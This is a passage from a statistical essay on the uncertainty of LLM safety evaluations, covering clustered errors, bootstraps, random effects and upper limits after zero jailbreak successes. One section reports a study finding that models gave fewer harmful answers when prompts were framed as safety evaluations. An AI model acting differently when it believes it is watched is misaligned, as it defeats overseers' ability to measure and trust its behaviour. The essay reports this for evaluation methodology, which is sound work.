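| 20 | 2.09 | 6.5% |
| 50 | 2.01 | 5.6% |

If each of the five requests in category E either always succeeds or always fails, the standard error is 24.5 points and the 95% interval extends 68 points on either side of 40%. The interval therefore includes every possible success rate.

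The table assumes normally distributed cluster totals, but pass rates near 0 or 1 don't produce them. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated more realistic data. They drew an overall success rate uniformly between 0 and 1, then generated clustered outcomes from a beta-binomial model whose intraclass correlation varied around one half. In small data sets, both the clustered interval and the interval that ignored clustering covered the true rate less often than their stated confidence level. The clustered interval used the normal threshold without a correction for few clusters, so the simulation doesn't show how well a corrected interval would do.

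### Unequal clusters

The factor J/(J − 1) scales every cluster's contribution to the variance equally. The bias-reduced variance CR2 instead scales up each cluster's residuals according to how strongly that cluster influences the fit. For a plain average of trials, it divides the square of each cluster's residual total by 1 − s, where s is the cluster's share of the trials. With ten equal clusters, every squared total rises by 11%, as it does with J/(J − 1). If one of the ten clusters contains half the trials, CR2 doubles its squared total, because that cluster pulls the overall average toward its own and so halves its apparent deviation.

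In a linear model, CR2 makes the variance estimate unbiased when the trials are independent with equal variance, and it usually removes most of the bias otherwise. Analysts also calculate the degrees of freedom separately, which can be far below J − 1 when a few clusters dominate, or when a predictor is fixed within clusters and only a few clusters have it. For example, a comparison of three filtered models with 17 unfiltered ones has about three degrees of freedom, rather than 18 or 19, because most of the uncertainty comes from the average of the three filtered models.

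### The wild cluster bootstrap

An analyst can also avoid the t distribution and build a reference distribution from the data. The wild cluster bootstrap does this in five steps:

1. Fit the model with the coefficient of interest fixed at zero, and keep the fitted values and residuals.
2. Draw one random weight for each cluster, in the simplest version +1 or −1, and multiply all the residuals in the cluster by it.
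3. Add the new residuals to the fitted values. The result is an artificial data set in which the null hypothesis is true.
4. Fit the full model to the artificial data and calculate the clustered t-statistic.
5. Repeat many times. The p-value is the share of artificial t-statistics at least as large, ignoring sign, as the real one.

Every trial in a cluster gets the same weight, which preserves the dependence within the cluster. The artificial outcomes can fall below 0 or above 1. A linear model can still be fitted to them, but logistic regression needs a modified version of the procedure.

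For the safety update with categories as clusters, the procedure reduces to flipping the signs of the eight changes (0, 0, −10, −20, −20, −30, 0 and 0 points). Eight clusters have 2^8 = 256 sign patterns, but flipping the sign of a zero does nothing, so the four nonzero changes give only 2^4 = 16 distinct patterns.

| Sum of the changes | Patterns, of 16 | t-statistic, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|
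| ±80 | 2 | 2.37 |
| ±60 | 2 | 1.53 |
| ±40 | 4 | 0.94 |
| ±20 | 6 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 |

The real data have a sum of −80, and two of the 16 patterns are at least as extreme, so the p-value is 0.125. The t test on the same eight changes gave 0.050. The real result is already the most extreme possible, so larger changes in the same four categories could not have lowered the bootstrap p-value.

In general, with J clusters that have non-zero changes, the smallest possible p-value is 2/2^J. That is 0.125 with four clusters, 0.063 with five and 0.031 with six, so a result can't be significant at the 5% level with fewer than six. To make more p-values possible, some analysts use six possible weights for each cluster, ±√(1/2), ±1 and ±√(3/2), named after the economist Matthew Webb. In the safety update, these give 6^4 = 1,296 distinct patterns. Of these, 58 have a t-statistic of at least 2.37,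 so the p-value is 0.045.

The same eight numbers give p-values of 0.125, 0.050 or 0.045. Webb's weights allow more distinct p-values but add no information about the categories. The sign-flipping version has a clearer justification because it is exact if, under the null hypothesis, each category was equally likely to go up or down by the same amount. A developer who wants to generalise to new categories should not call this update's effect significant.

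### Twenty items

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested whether models behave differently when a prompt is presented as part of a safety evaluation. They wrote two paraphrases of each of 20 requests and put each paraphrase in three frames: an evaluation, a live conversation with a user, and a neutral request. Each model responded seven times to each version, giving 840 responses per model, but the sample size for a claim about requests in general is still 20.

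One test compares the open-weight model OLMo-3 before and after the training that turns it into an assistant, to see whether that training changed the effect of evaluation framing on refusals. The ordinary clustered test gave p = 0.050, and a pairs cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole requests, gave p = 0.062. These values are too close to justify different conclusions, even though they fall on different sides of the conventional 0.05 threshold.

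The corresponding p-value for harmful answers rose to 0.18 under the bootstrap. Harmful answers were rare, and 29 of the assistant model's 48 came from one request. When the bootstrap redraws the 20 requests, it leaves that one out 36% of the time (0.95^20), so the standard error varies widely between redraws. The estimate kept the same sign in 99.5% of redraws.

At this sample size, Burnat and Davidson rely mainly on a rank test of the differences for each request, which has the same problem with zeros as the safety update. Evaluation framing lowered the assistant model's rate of harmful answers by 3.6 points compared with the live-conversation frame. The rate fell for six requests, rose for none and didn't change for 14. They report p = 0.024, but an exact sign-flipping test with six non-zero differences can't give a p-value below 0.031, so their figure presumably comes from a large-sample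 approximation.

The choice of judge mattered more than any of these corrections. Under a second judge, most of the differences between model families lost significance.

### Four models and 18 topics

In many evaluations every model answers every prompt. The data are then crossed: each response belongs to a prompt and to a model, and neither grouping sits inside the other. A simple description of the outcome is

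outcome = average + model effect + prompt effect + remainder.

With I models, J prompts and K responses to each combination, the variance of the overall average is

σ²(model)/I + σ²(prompt)/J + σ²(remainder)/(IJK).

Adding prompts shrinks the second and third terms but leaves the first unchanged. As with a fixed list of harm categories, the first term drops out if the evaluator only wants to describe the I models in the test. The uncertainty for a claim about a wider group, such as models from one country or with one kind of safety training, has to include it.

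In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) show how far the two answers can differ. They asked four Chinese-developed models for help with lawful political activities on 18 topics. Half of the requests involved organising other people, and half involved only expressing an opinion. Organising raised the refusal rate by 27.1 points for political requests and by 8.3 points for similar non-political ones, such as a charity book drive. The difference of 18.8 points measures the extra sensitivity to political organising.

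| Method | p-value for the 18.8 points |
|---|---|
| Clustered by topic | 0.037 |
| Clustered by model, normal threshold | 0.02 |
| Clustered by model, t with 3 degrees of freedom | 0.11 |
| Wild bootstrap over four models | 0.26 |

The first and last values are from the paper. The other two follow from its model-clustered standard error of 8.2 points. The model-clustered result looks stronger than the topic-clustered one only if the analyst ignores that there are just four clusters.

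The estimated effect of political organising on its own has a similar weakness. The estimate is 27.1 points, with a standard error of 3.0 when clustered by topic. But the effect was 49 points for Doubao, 42 for Qwen, 19 for Kimi and −2 for DeepSeek. Treating the four models as a sample gives a standard error of 11.6 points, and a sign-flipping test gives a p-value of 0.25. The topic-clustered result is convincing evidence about the average of these four models on new topics, but it provides little evidence about a fifth model.

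The finding about China itself is much more consistent. All four models refused requests about China more often than the same requests about foreign countries, by 38 to 79 points. Liu and colleagues report a model-clustered bootstrap p-value below 0.001, which can't be right for four clusters with Webb's weights. The four weights are equal in six of the 1,296 possible patterns, and the bootstrap t-statistic then has the same size as the real one, so the p-value can't fall below about 0.005. Calculating it over all the patterns with the four published gaps gives a p-value of about 0.04.

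Liu and colleagues compared four Chinese and four American models and found that the gap between the two groups was 18.4 points larger for political requests than for other harmful ones. They then ran a randomization test, reassigning the labels "Chinese" and "American" in all 70 possible ways. About a quarter of the assignments produced a difference at least as large (p = 0.243). They preferred this test because, citing MacKinnon and Webb, they note that the wild bootstrap rejects too often with four clusters per group. Their result also depended heavily on which models they included, since the difference was −0.9 points without GPT-4o and Gemini.

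A randomization test has an exact false positive rate only if every assignment of the labels to the models was equally likely. A model's country of origin is not assigned at random, so the test is best seen as a check on whether chance differences between eight models could explain the gap.

### The provider effect in RefusalBench

*RefusalBench* has a larger crossed design. Its 141 prompts form 47 matched triples, each describing the same protein-design task with three different targets: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and one from a toxin or a tightly regulated agent. Nineteen models answered every prompt five times in May 2026. The main regression uses 18 of them, leaving out NVIDIA's model because it was added later with different judges.

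The odds of refusal were 21.0 times as high for Anthropic's four models as for the other 14, after adjusting for the type of task and the level of risk. Clustering by prompt gives an interval from 14.6 to 30.3, while clustering by model gives one from 5.7 to 77.6. The paper favors the wider interval because whether a model comes from Anthropic varies between models, not between prompts. On the log-odds scale, the standard error clustered by model is 3.6 times as large as the one clustered by prompt (0.67 compared with 0.19).

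Two-way clustering accounts for both sources of dependence. The analyst adds the variance clustered by prompt to the variance clustered by model, then subtracts the variance clustered by prompt-and-model combination, because the sum counts pairs of responses from the same model to the same prompt twice. The paper doesn't report a two-way interval, but leaving out the subtraction gives an interval of 5.4 to 82, which is at least as wide as the two-way interval would be. Models contribute almost all of the uncertainty.

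*RefusalBench* clusters by prompt, although prompts in the same triple share a task and most of their wording. The triple is the more natural cluster, because someone repeating the study would write new tasks and make three prompts from each. The paper doesn't report an analysis clustered by triple, but that change could at most triple the variance, which would happen if the three prompts in every triple had identical totals. The interval would then run from 11 to 40, still much narrower than the one clustered by model.

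Clustering by triple instead of by prompt might even narrow the confidence interval. Anthropic's models refused 43.8% of the prompts about human proteins, compared with 12.9% for the other models, an odds ratio of about 5. For prompts about dangerous pathogens, the rates were 93.1% and 16.5%, an odds ratio of about 68. A single odds ratio of 21 is therefore too high for the human protein prompts and too low for the pathogen prompts. Every triple contains one prompt of each kind, so these errors partly cancel in the triple's total, whereas clustering by prompt counts them as random variation.

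### Four models from one company

The model-clustered interval relies on a large-sample threshold, but only four of the 18 models are Anthropic's. If models varied equally within both groups, the comparison would have about five degrees of freedom. The threshold would rise from 1.96 to 2.57 and the interval would widen to roughly 3.8–117, before any correction for bias.

The groups vary by very different amounts. Refusal rates range from 74.6% to 90.9% for Anthropic's models and from 0.1% to 94.6% for the other 14. The averages are 78.9% for Anthropic's models and 18.2% for the others, a difference of 60.7 points. Letting each group have its own spread gives a standard error of 8.9 points for the difference and a 95% interval from 42 to 80. Assuming a common spread gives a standard error of 15.2 points and an interval from 28 to 93. The first calculation relies on four models to estimate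 how much Anthropic's models vary. Three of them are successive versions of Claude Opus, and versions 4.5 and 4.6 gave the same majority response on all 141 prompts, so those two are hardly separate draws.

Neither calculation supports a general claim about providers, because Anthropic is only one provider. If an analyst clustered by company, the estimating equation for the Anthropic indicator would make the company's residuals sum to zero. Anthropic would then add nothing to the estimated variance, as if its effect were known exactly. CR2 would also fail, because its correction would require dividing by zero.

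The p-value from a permutation test depends on whether the units are models or companies. Of the 3,060 ways to choose four of the 18 models, only eight have an average refusal rate as high as that of Anthropic's four, so treating models as the units would give a p-value of 0.003. But the 18 models come from 12 companies, and Anthropic's average ranks second, behind Moonshot AI, whose Kimi K2.6 refused 94.6% of the time. With companies as the units, ranking second out of 12 gives a p-value of 0.17.

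The prompt-clustered interval is still suitable for describing these particular models. Anyone who sends such prompts to the four Claude models will see many more refusals than with most of the others. The same applies to a comparison of two named versions. Between Opus 4.6 and 4.7, 23 prompts changed from mostly answered to mostly refused, and none changed in the other direction. *RefusalBench* tests this change on 703 pairs of single responses, which counts five repeats of a prompt as five separate pieces of evidence. The 23 prompts are enough evidence of a change by themselves, because 23 changes in the same direction would occur by chance about once in four million tests.

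All the models in the main experiment also received the same short system prompt, so no clustering method can account for its effect. In a follow-up with 36 of the prompts, an instruction to refuse when in doubt raised the refusal rate of Amazon's Nova Pro to 86.7%, from 0% under three other alternatives. Claude Opus 4.7's rate stayed between 94% and 100% throughout. The size of the provider gap therefore depends on the system prompt.

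### Crossed random effects and the reported ρ

Instead of correcting standard errors afterwards, an analyst can put the model and prompt effects into the regression:

logit P(refusal) = xβ + u(model) + v(prompt).

u and v are random effects. Each model has its own u, drawn from a normal distribution with variance σ²(u), and each prompt has its own v, drawn from a normal distribution with variance σ²(v). Fitting the regression estimates both variances along with β. *RefusalBench* reports variances of 2.70 for models and 0.85 for prompts. A model one standard deviation above average therefore has 5.2 times the average model's odds of refusing, and a prompt one standard deviation above average multiplies the odds by 2.5.

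These variances explain why the choice of cluster matters so much. The difference between the averages of four and 14 models has a variance of 2.70 × (1/4 + 1/14) = 0.87 from the model effects alone. The prompt effects cancel out, since both groups answered the same prompts. Even if they didn't, 141 prompts would add only 0.85/141 = 0.006. (The cancellation is complete only if a prompt shifts every model equally. If the gap between providers differs from prompt to prompt, the regression needs another random effect for that.)

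The paper gives a different impression where it justifies clustering by prompt. It reports an intraclass correlation of 0.022 for prompts and a between-prompt variance of 0.405 on the log-odds scale, but doesn't specify the scale of the correlation. Logistic regression has a residual variance of π²/3, or 3.29, on the log-odds scale, so the correlation on that scale would be 0.405/(0.405 + 3.29) = 0.11. The paper describes 0.022 as a share of the total outcome variance, so it more likely refers to the refusals, coded as 0 and 1. On that scale, the large differences between models increase the total variance, which makes the share due to prompts look small.

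Neither value would be negligible for an overall refusal rate. Each prompt has 90 responses in the regression, five from each of 18 models, so the design effect is 1 + 89 × 0.022 = 3.0 with the lower value and 10.8 with the higher one. A small correlation within prompts also wouldn't imply that the correlation within models is small.

### Partial pooling

Random effects also change the estimate for each group. For eight harm categories, an analyst could report each category's own rate or assign all of them the common average. A hierarchical model does something in between, called partial pooling. The beta-binomial has the simplest formula. With x successes in n trials, an overall mean μ and precision κ, the estimated rate for a category is

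(x + μκ)/(n + κ).

A category's estimate is a weighted average of its own rate, with weight n/(n + κ), and the overall mean. If κ is 20, a category with 1 success in 20 and an overall mean of 30% has an estimate of 17.5%. With the κ of 0.77 fitted to the safety update, the same category's estimate stays near 6%, because the categories clearly differ and the overall mean is a poor guide to any one of them. A hierarchical logistic model works the same way, but it uses normal distributions on the log-odds scale and has no simple formula for the estimate. HiBayES, a software package from the UK AI Security Institute, fits hierarchical Bayesian models of this kind to evaluation results.

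Partial pooling is more useful for the effects of the update, which are harder to measure than the rates. The eight categories' changes have a variance of 143 squared percentage points. If all the trials were independent, sampling noise would account for about 79 of that on average, leaving 64 for real differences between the categories' effects. In category F, the noise variance is 225, so the category's own change gets a weight of 64/(64 + 225) = 0.22, and its estimated effect shrinks from −30 points to about −14. The raw change was the largest of eight noisy estimates, so some of it was probably due to chance.

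This result assumes that different wordings succeed or fail independently. If the four wordings of a request always had the same outcome, the average noise variance would be four times as large, or 318, which exceeds the observed variance of 143. There would then be no evidence that the effects differ, and the model would estimate −10 points for every category, including those where no jailbreak succeeded before or after. An evaluator who fits a hierarchical model to category totals without a level for base requests can therefore mistake variation from the choice of requests for differences between categories.

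### What hierarchical models cost

A hierarchical model usually assumes that group effects are normal on the log-odds scale, which a cluster-robust method does not, and real group effects don't always look normal. In the *RefusalBench* regression, ten of the 14 models from other companies refuse less than 10% of the time, while Kimi refuses 95%. A forecast for the next model would depend heavily on how much probability the assumed distribution gives to such outliers.

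Few groups also make the variance between groups hard to estimate. Even if the group effects were normal and the analyst could measure each one exactly, the 95% interval for their true standard deviation would run from 0.57 to 3.7 times the observed value with four groups, from 0.66 to 2.0 times with eight, and from 0.75 to 1.5 times with 18.

A Bayesian model needs a prior distribution for this standard deviation, and with only four groups the result depends heavily on that prior. In the political study, the effect of organising had an observed standard deviation of 23 points across the four models, which is compatible with true values from 13 to 87 points. The average effect of 27 points is about four standard errors from zero if the true value is 13, but only 0.6 if it is 87. A prior that favours similar models therefore gives stronger evidence of an average effect than one that allows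 large differences. An analyst should show the result under both priors.

Bowyer and colleagues nevertheless recommend Bayesian intervals for small evaluations, partly because these intervals are easy to extend to clustered questions. Their simulations of independent questions support this, but the test favours the Bayesian method. The true success rates are drawn from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian analysis uses as its prior, so the Bayesian interval has the right average coverage by construction. The ordinary 95% interval covered the true rate only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 questions. The Wilson interval, which uses no prior, also did well with independent questions, but it can't account for clusters.

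## Categories with no successes or no failures

The fractional logit and the beta-binomial can both be fitted to data that include a category with no successes, but this doesn't guarantee that they measure how uncertain the zero is. In the hypothetical safety update, categories A and B had no successful jailbreaks on either version, and category C fell from two to none. The developer would presumably like to call all three safe, but whether that is justified depends on how uncertain those zeros are.

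### Upper limits after 0 of 20

After 0 successes in 20 prompts, the usual standard error is zero, so the ordinary 95% interval runs from 0% to 0%. With one, two or three successes, the interval extends below 0%.

An exact limit starts from the chance of the observed result. If the true rate is p and the prompts are independent, 20 prompts produce no successes with probability (1 − p)^20. Setting this to 5% gives

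p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 13.9%.

The one-sided 95% limit is the failure rate above which a result with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time. The two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval allows only 2.5% for error on each side, which raises the limit to 16.8% for 20 prompts. A quick estimate of the one-sided limit is 3/n, or 15% for 20 prompts, because −log(0.05) is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

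The Wilson interval keeps the normal approximation but calculates the standard error from each candidate rate p instead of the observed one. With z = 1.96 and an observed rate of zero, the limit solves p² = z²p(1 − p)/n, so

p = z²/(n + z²) = 3.84/23.84 = 16.1%.

| Result | Ordinary | Wilson, two-sided | Clopper-Pearson, two-sided | Exact, one-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0% | 16.1% | 16.8% | 13.9% |
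| 0 of 100 | 0% | 3.7% | 3.6% | 3.0% |
| 0 of 520 | 0% | 0.73% | 0.71% | 0.57% |

Category G, with 20 successes in 20, is the mirror image. Its true rate could be as low as 86.1% by the one-sided limit.

### How often the intervals contain the true rate

Bowyer and colleagues simulated independent questions and found that, with 100 questions, the ordinary 95% interval covered the true rate only 92.5% of the time. That figure combines 100 true rates, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, with 200 data sets for each. They recommend the Wilson or the Bayesian interval because Clopper-Pearson intervals, whose coverage never falls below the stated level, are often wider than necessary.

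The 2.5-point shortfall is an average over uniformly drawn true rates, only 5% of which are below 5%, so it understates the problem for safety tests, which often deal with rates that low. If the true rate is 1% and the test has 100 independent prompts, there are no successes 37% of the time. The ordinary interval then shrinks to the single point zero and misses the true rate, so its coverage is only 63%. In the same setting, the Wilson interval covers the true rate 92% of the time and the Clopper-Pearson interval 98%.

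Intervals also collapse to zero width on real benchmarks. Bowyer and colleagues found such intervals on a 15-question mathematics competition, and bootstrapping did not help. A bootstrap only redraws observed outcomes, so resampling 20 failures always produces 20 failures.

### How the Bayesian limit depends on the prior

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior distribution for the true rate. If the prior is a beta distribution with parameters a and b, the posterior after 0 successes in n trials is a beta distribution with parameters a and b + n. The 95% upper limit is the 95th percentile of this posterior.

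| Prior (a, b) | Limit after 0 of 20 | Limit after 0 of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the same as the exact limit | 13.9% | 1.49% |
| (1, 1), uniform | 13.3% | 1.48% |
| (0.5, 0.5), the Jeffreys prior | 9.0% | 0.95% |
| (0.20, 0.57), fitted to the safety update | 5.0% | 0.51% |
| (1, 99), an expected rate of 1% | 2.5% | 1.00% |

The last prior counts as much as 100 earlier prompts, so its influence fades as the test grows. The choice between the uniform and Jeffreys priors, both standard "uninformative" choices, continues to matter. The Jeffreys limit is about a third lower than the uniform limit with either 20 or 200 prompts. The data rule out high rates but can't distinguish between very low ones, so how much probability goes to the lowest rates depends on the prior.

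The fourth prior is the beta distribution that the beta-binomial fit implied for categories after the update. Using it is a form of partial pooling, because the prior comes from the other categories. The resulting limit of 5.0% is reasonable if category A resembles a random draw from the same distribution. The calculation also treats that distribution as known, although it was estimated from only 16 cells, so a full Bayesian analysis would give a less certain answer.

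A Bayesian interval can also exclude zero after a test with no successes. With the uniform prior, the usual 95% interval leaves out 2.5% of the probability at each end and runs from 0.12% to 16.1%. If a filter blocks every request in the category, so that the true rate is exactly zero, this interval always excludes the true rate. An interval made of the most probable rates includes zero, running from 0% to 13.3%.

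### Coefficients that run off to infinity

Zeros cause a different problem in a regression. Suppose category A has its own coefficient α and the same success rate on both versions. Its 0 successes in 40 trials contribute 40 log(1 − G(α)) to the log-likelihood.

| α | Fitted rate | Contribution to the log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 4.7% | −1.94 |
| −6 | 0.25% | −0.10 |
| −10 | 0.005% | −0.002 |

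The contribution keeps rising towards zero but never reaches it, so it has no maximum at any finite α. The fractional logit maximises the same criterion, so it has the same problem.

This is a case of separation, where some combination of predictors divides the passes from the failures. *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models* (Kosmidis and Firth, 2018) gives Albert and Anderson's 1984 definition. Separation is complete if the combination is positive for every observation with a pass and negative for every one without. It is quasi-complete if some observations lie exactly on the dividing line. Albert and Anderson proved that a logistic regression has an infinite estimate if and only if one of these conditions holds. In the safety update with category terms, separation is quasi-complete because categories A, B and G separate perfectly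 while D, E, F and H don't.

Software doesn't always warn that an estimate is infinite. Kosmidis and Firth estimated the strength of basketball teams from 262 games, with the San Antonio Spurs as the reference team. The Philadelphia 76ers had lost all 17 of their games. A standard R function gave them a coefficient of −19.24 with a standard error of 844.97, and no error message. Both numbers should be infinite in size, and the printed values only reflect where the algorithm stopped. Taken literally, they imply no evidence that the 76ers were weaker than the Spurs, who had won 13 of 17.

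In a model with category terms, categories A, B and G provide no information about a common odds ratio for the safety update. Once α is near minus infinity, the fitted rate in A is almost zero whether the update halves the odds or doubles them. Counting leads to the same conclusion, because zero successes can be divided between the two versions in only one way.

Category C does contribute to the common odds ratio, because its two successes both came before the update. But if the model gives C its own coefficient for the update, C's log-odds go from log(2/18) = −2.20 to minus infinity, so the coefficient is infinite. In percentage points, the change is still −10 for C and 0 for A.

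### Robust standard errors that vanish

The robust variance uses squared residuals instead of the binomial formula, but it also gives an estimated standard error of zero for the rate in a cell with no successes and its own coefficient. The fitted rate in such a cell is zero, so every residual is zero. Clustering doesn't change this, because the residuals in each cluster also sum to zero.

On the logit scale the result can look even more convincing. Suppose the algorithm stops at −19 for a cell with 0 of 20. The fitted rate G is then e^−19, or about one in 178 million. Each residual is −G, so B = 20G², while A is approximately 20G. The robust variance is

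20G²/(20G)² = 1/20,

which gives a standard error of 0.22. Read literally, 20 prompts have shown that the success rate is between one in 277 million and one in 115 million. The model-based standard error for the same cell is about 3,000, which would suggest that the test revealed nothing. The true position is the exact limit of 13.9%.

Variance estimates of zero matter much less for the update's average effect than for its effect in category A. The average effect has a standard error of 3.1 points if the categories are treated as fixed and the trials as independent. Seven of the 16 cells are at 0% or 100% and add nothing to this figure. Using posterior variances for those seven cells, with the Jeffreys or the uniform prior, raises it to between 3.3 and 3.5 points. The effect in category A alone has no usable standard error without such a correction.

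The change in category C lies between these two cases. The ordinary formula gives −10 points with an interval from −23 to +3, and all of that uncertainty comes from the 2 of 20 before the update. Bowyer and colleagues mention a better method, published by Newcombe in 1998, which builds an interval for the difference from the two Wilson intervals. Those are 2.8% to 30.1% before and 0% to 16.1% after. The upper end of the new interval is

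−10 + √(16.1² + 7.2²) = +8 points,

where 16.1 and 7.2 are the distances from the observed rates to the relevant Wilson limits. The lower end, calculated in the same way, is −30 points.

### What the remedies assume

The simplest remedy is to drop the affected categories. This doesn't change the common odds ratio, because categories A, B and G had no influence on it. It is a mistake for the average effect, which changes from −10 points to −16. Some analysts instead drop predictors until every coefficient is finite. Gelman, Jakulin and colleagues (2008), in *A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models*, cite Zorn's objection that this usually removes the strongest predictors, which are the most likely to separate the data.

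An exact test avoids estimating the coefficient. Fisher's exact test takes the total of two successes in category C as given and asks how often both would fall among the 20 trials before the update by chance:

(20 × 19)/(40 × 39) = 0.244.

The p-value is 0.49 when we also count the equally extreme case in which both successes come after the update. Category C would have needed five successes before the update and none after to reach p < 0.05. Fisher's test tends to be conservative. Bowyer and colleagues cite Altham's 1969 result that the test corresponds to a Bayesian analysis with extreme priors, one favouring a perfect pass rate for one model and the other favouring a zero pass rate for its competitor.

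Fisher's test also treats the two sets of trials as independent, although the developer ran the same 20 prompts twice. The software that Chandrahas describes includes McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts whose outcome changed. In category C, two prompts went from success to failure and none went the other way, so the exact p-value is 0.50. Neither test accounts for prompts that reword the same request. If the two prompts that changed were wordings of one request, only one request changed, and a sign-flipping test on requests gives p = 1.

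Firth's penalty keeps the regression and makes every coefficient finite. Proposed by Firth in 1993 to reduce bias, it adds half the logarithm of the determinant of the information matrix to the log-likelihood:

log-likelihood + ½ log |X′WX|.

Here X holds the predictors and W the binomial variance n G(1 − G) of each cell. For a single cell with its own coefficient, the determinant is just n G(1 − G), so apart from a constant the penalty is

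½ log G + ½ log(1 − G).

The penalty has the same effect as adding half a success and half a failure, so the estimate for 0 of 20 becomes 0.5/21 = 2.4%. Kosmidis and Firth proved that the penalised estimates are always finite as long as no predictor is a linear combination of the others.

With several predictors, the penalty adds artificial trials to each cell in proportion to its leverage, h, which measures the cell's influence on its own fitted value. The equations in Kosmidis and Firth imply that the penalised estimates solve the ordinary equations after each cell receives h/2 successes and h/2 failures, rather than half a success and half a failure. The leverages add up to the number of coefficients, so a model for the safety update with eight category levels and one update effect gains nine artificial trials in total, spread over 16 cells.

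The penalty pulls the fitted rates towards 50%, which is a strange direction for a category where jailbreaks probably almost never work. Some researchers multiply the log-determinant by 0.1 instead of 0.5 when predicting rare events, which would lower the estimate for 0 of 20 from 2.4% to 0.5%. Kosmidis and Firth describe the choice of multiplier as an open question.

For 0 of 20, an interval of the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors on the logit scale runs from 0.14% to 30%, and its upper limit is almost twice the exact one. *Tuning in ridge logistic regression to solve separation* (2020) notes that statisticians recommend profile intervals instead, which contain every value whose penalised likelihood is close enough to the maximum. The profile interval runs from 0.02% to 15.0%, so its upper limit is close to the exact one, but it would always miss a true rate of one in 10,000.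 Kosmidis and Firth point out that every such interval fails for sufficiently extreme true values, because 20 trials allow only a limited number of results.

Gelman and colleagues prefer a prior that an analyst can interpret directly. They observe that a change of 5 in the log-odds moves a probability from about 1% to 50%, and that larger effects are rare. After putting the predictors on a common scale, they give each coefficient a Cauchy prior centred on zero with a scale of 2.5. This prior puts 70% of its probability on effects between −5 and 5, but its long tails allow a very large effect if the data support one. In a model with only an intercept, using this prior resembles adding half a success and half a failure to the data.

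Applied to category C alone, these methods give different odds ratios for the update.

| Method | Main assumption | Odds ratio in category C |
|---|---|---|
| Separate coefficient, no penalty | None about the size of the effect | 0 |
| Firth's penalty | Half a success and half a failure in each cell | 0.18 |
| Cauchy prior | The effect is probably moderate | 0.22 |
| One coefficient for all categories | The odds ratio is the same everywhere | 0.29 |

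The ranking reflects how much each method adds to two successes in 40 trials. The ordinary 95% interval around Firth's estimate runs from below 0.01 to above 4, so there is too little data to choose among the four.

Partial pooling lies between the first and last rows, but pooling estimated effects instead of fitting the counts can reintroduce the problem. When the update's effects were pooled in percentage points, category F's own change got a weight of 0.22 because its sampling variance was large. The same formula gives category A a sampling variance of zero and therefore a weight of 1. Its estimated effect stays at exactly 0 points, as if 20 prompts per version had measured it perfectly. A hierarchical model fitted to the counts avoids this because the binomial likelihood allows the true rate to be small but positive when the observed count is zero.

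### Zeros from clustered prompts

All of these limits treat the 20 prompts in a category as independent, but the prompts are four wordings of each of five base requests. Correcting for this dependence requires the intraclass correlation ρ. A category without successes contains no information about ρ, because estimates of ρ compare the variation in outcomes between requests with the variation within them, and here every outcome is the same. In the beta-binomial model, a mean close to zero fits the data equally well for every value of ρ. For correlated data, Chandrahas recommends a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters. This is good advice in general, but the bootstrap returns an interval from 0% to 0% when every cluster contains only failures.

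The analyst therefore has to assume a value or borrow one. One approach divides the 20 trials by the design effect and puts the result into the exact formula. With ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 2.5, which gives eight effective trials and a limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/8) = 31%. Kaur (2026) objects in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that the exact interval is defined for a whole number of independent trials, while the design effect only corrects a variance. Kaur recommends modelling the dependence directly, for example with a beta-binomial. For five requests in four wordings, the two methods give these one-sided 95% limits.

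| ρ | Effective number of trials | Limit from effective trials | Limit from the beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| 0.1 | 15.4 | 17.7% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 10.5 | 25% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 8 | 31% | 26% |
| 1 | 5 | 45% | 45% |

The methods agree at both ends of the range of ρ. In between, they differ by up to about five points because ρ alone doesn't determine how often all four wordings fail together. With either method, assumptions about dependence can more than triple the limit.

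The most natural source for a borrowed ρ is the same test suite. Categories D, E and F had both successes and failures, so their results for each base request would show how often different wordings get the same result. The borrowed value could still be wrong for category A, where the model may refuse for a different reason. Values from other benchmarks are a weaker guide, since those implied by Miller's results ranged from about 0.1 to 0.54.

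The 45% limit holds for any dependence between wordings, so you don't need a value of ρ to calculate it. If no wording of any of the five requests succeeded, the chance that a new request has at least one successful wording is at most 45%, by the exact formula for 0 of 5. The average success rate over wordings can't exceed that chance. The limit is valid provided the five requests are independent draws from the requests the developer cares about.

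Repeated samples of one prompt raise the same issue at a smaller scale. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) sent 5,694 prompts from the safety benchmark AIRBench to two open-weight models, five times each. They then ran a separate test with 150 responses per prompt. A failure here is an unsafe response.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
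|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, 5 per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe responses, 150 per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with no failure in 5 responses | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Of these, prompts that failed in the longer test | 790 (16.0%) | 214 (3.8%) |

The short test measured the overall rate accurately because it covered thousands of prompts, but it estimated the rates for individual prompts poorly, as expected from the exact limit for 0 of 5. Even fewer samples per prompt are common. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that, with three responses per prompt, most prompts show no failures for several models. When none of 3 independent responses fails, the exact upper limit on the prompt's failure rate is 63%.

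Some of the late failures may be errors by the automatic judge, which agreed with a human rater on 80% of 200 responses. If a judge wrongly flags one safe response in a thousand, 150 responses to a perfectly safe prompt will include at least one false alarm 14% of the time. Gemma's figure of 3.8% suggests that false alarms were rarer than one in a thousand, at least on Gemma's responses.

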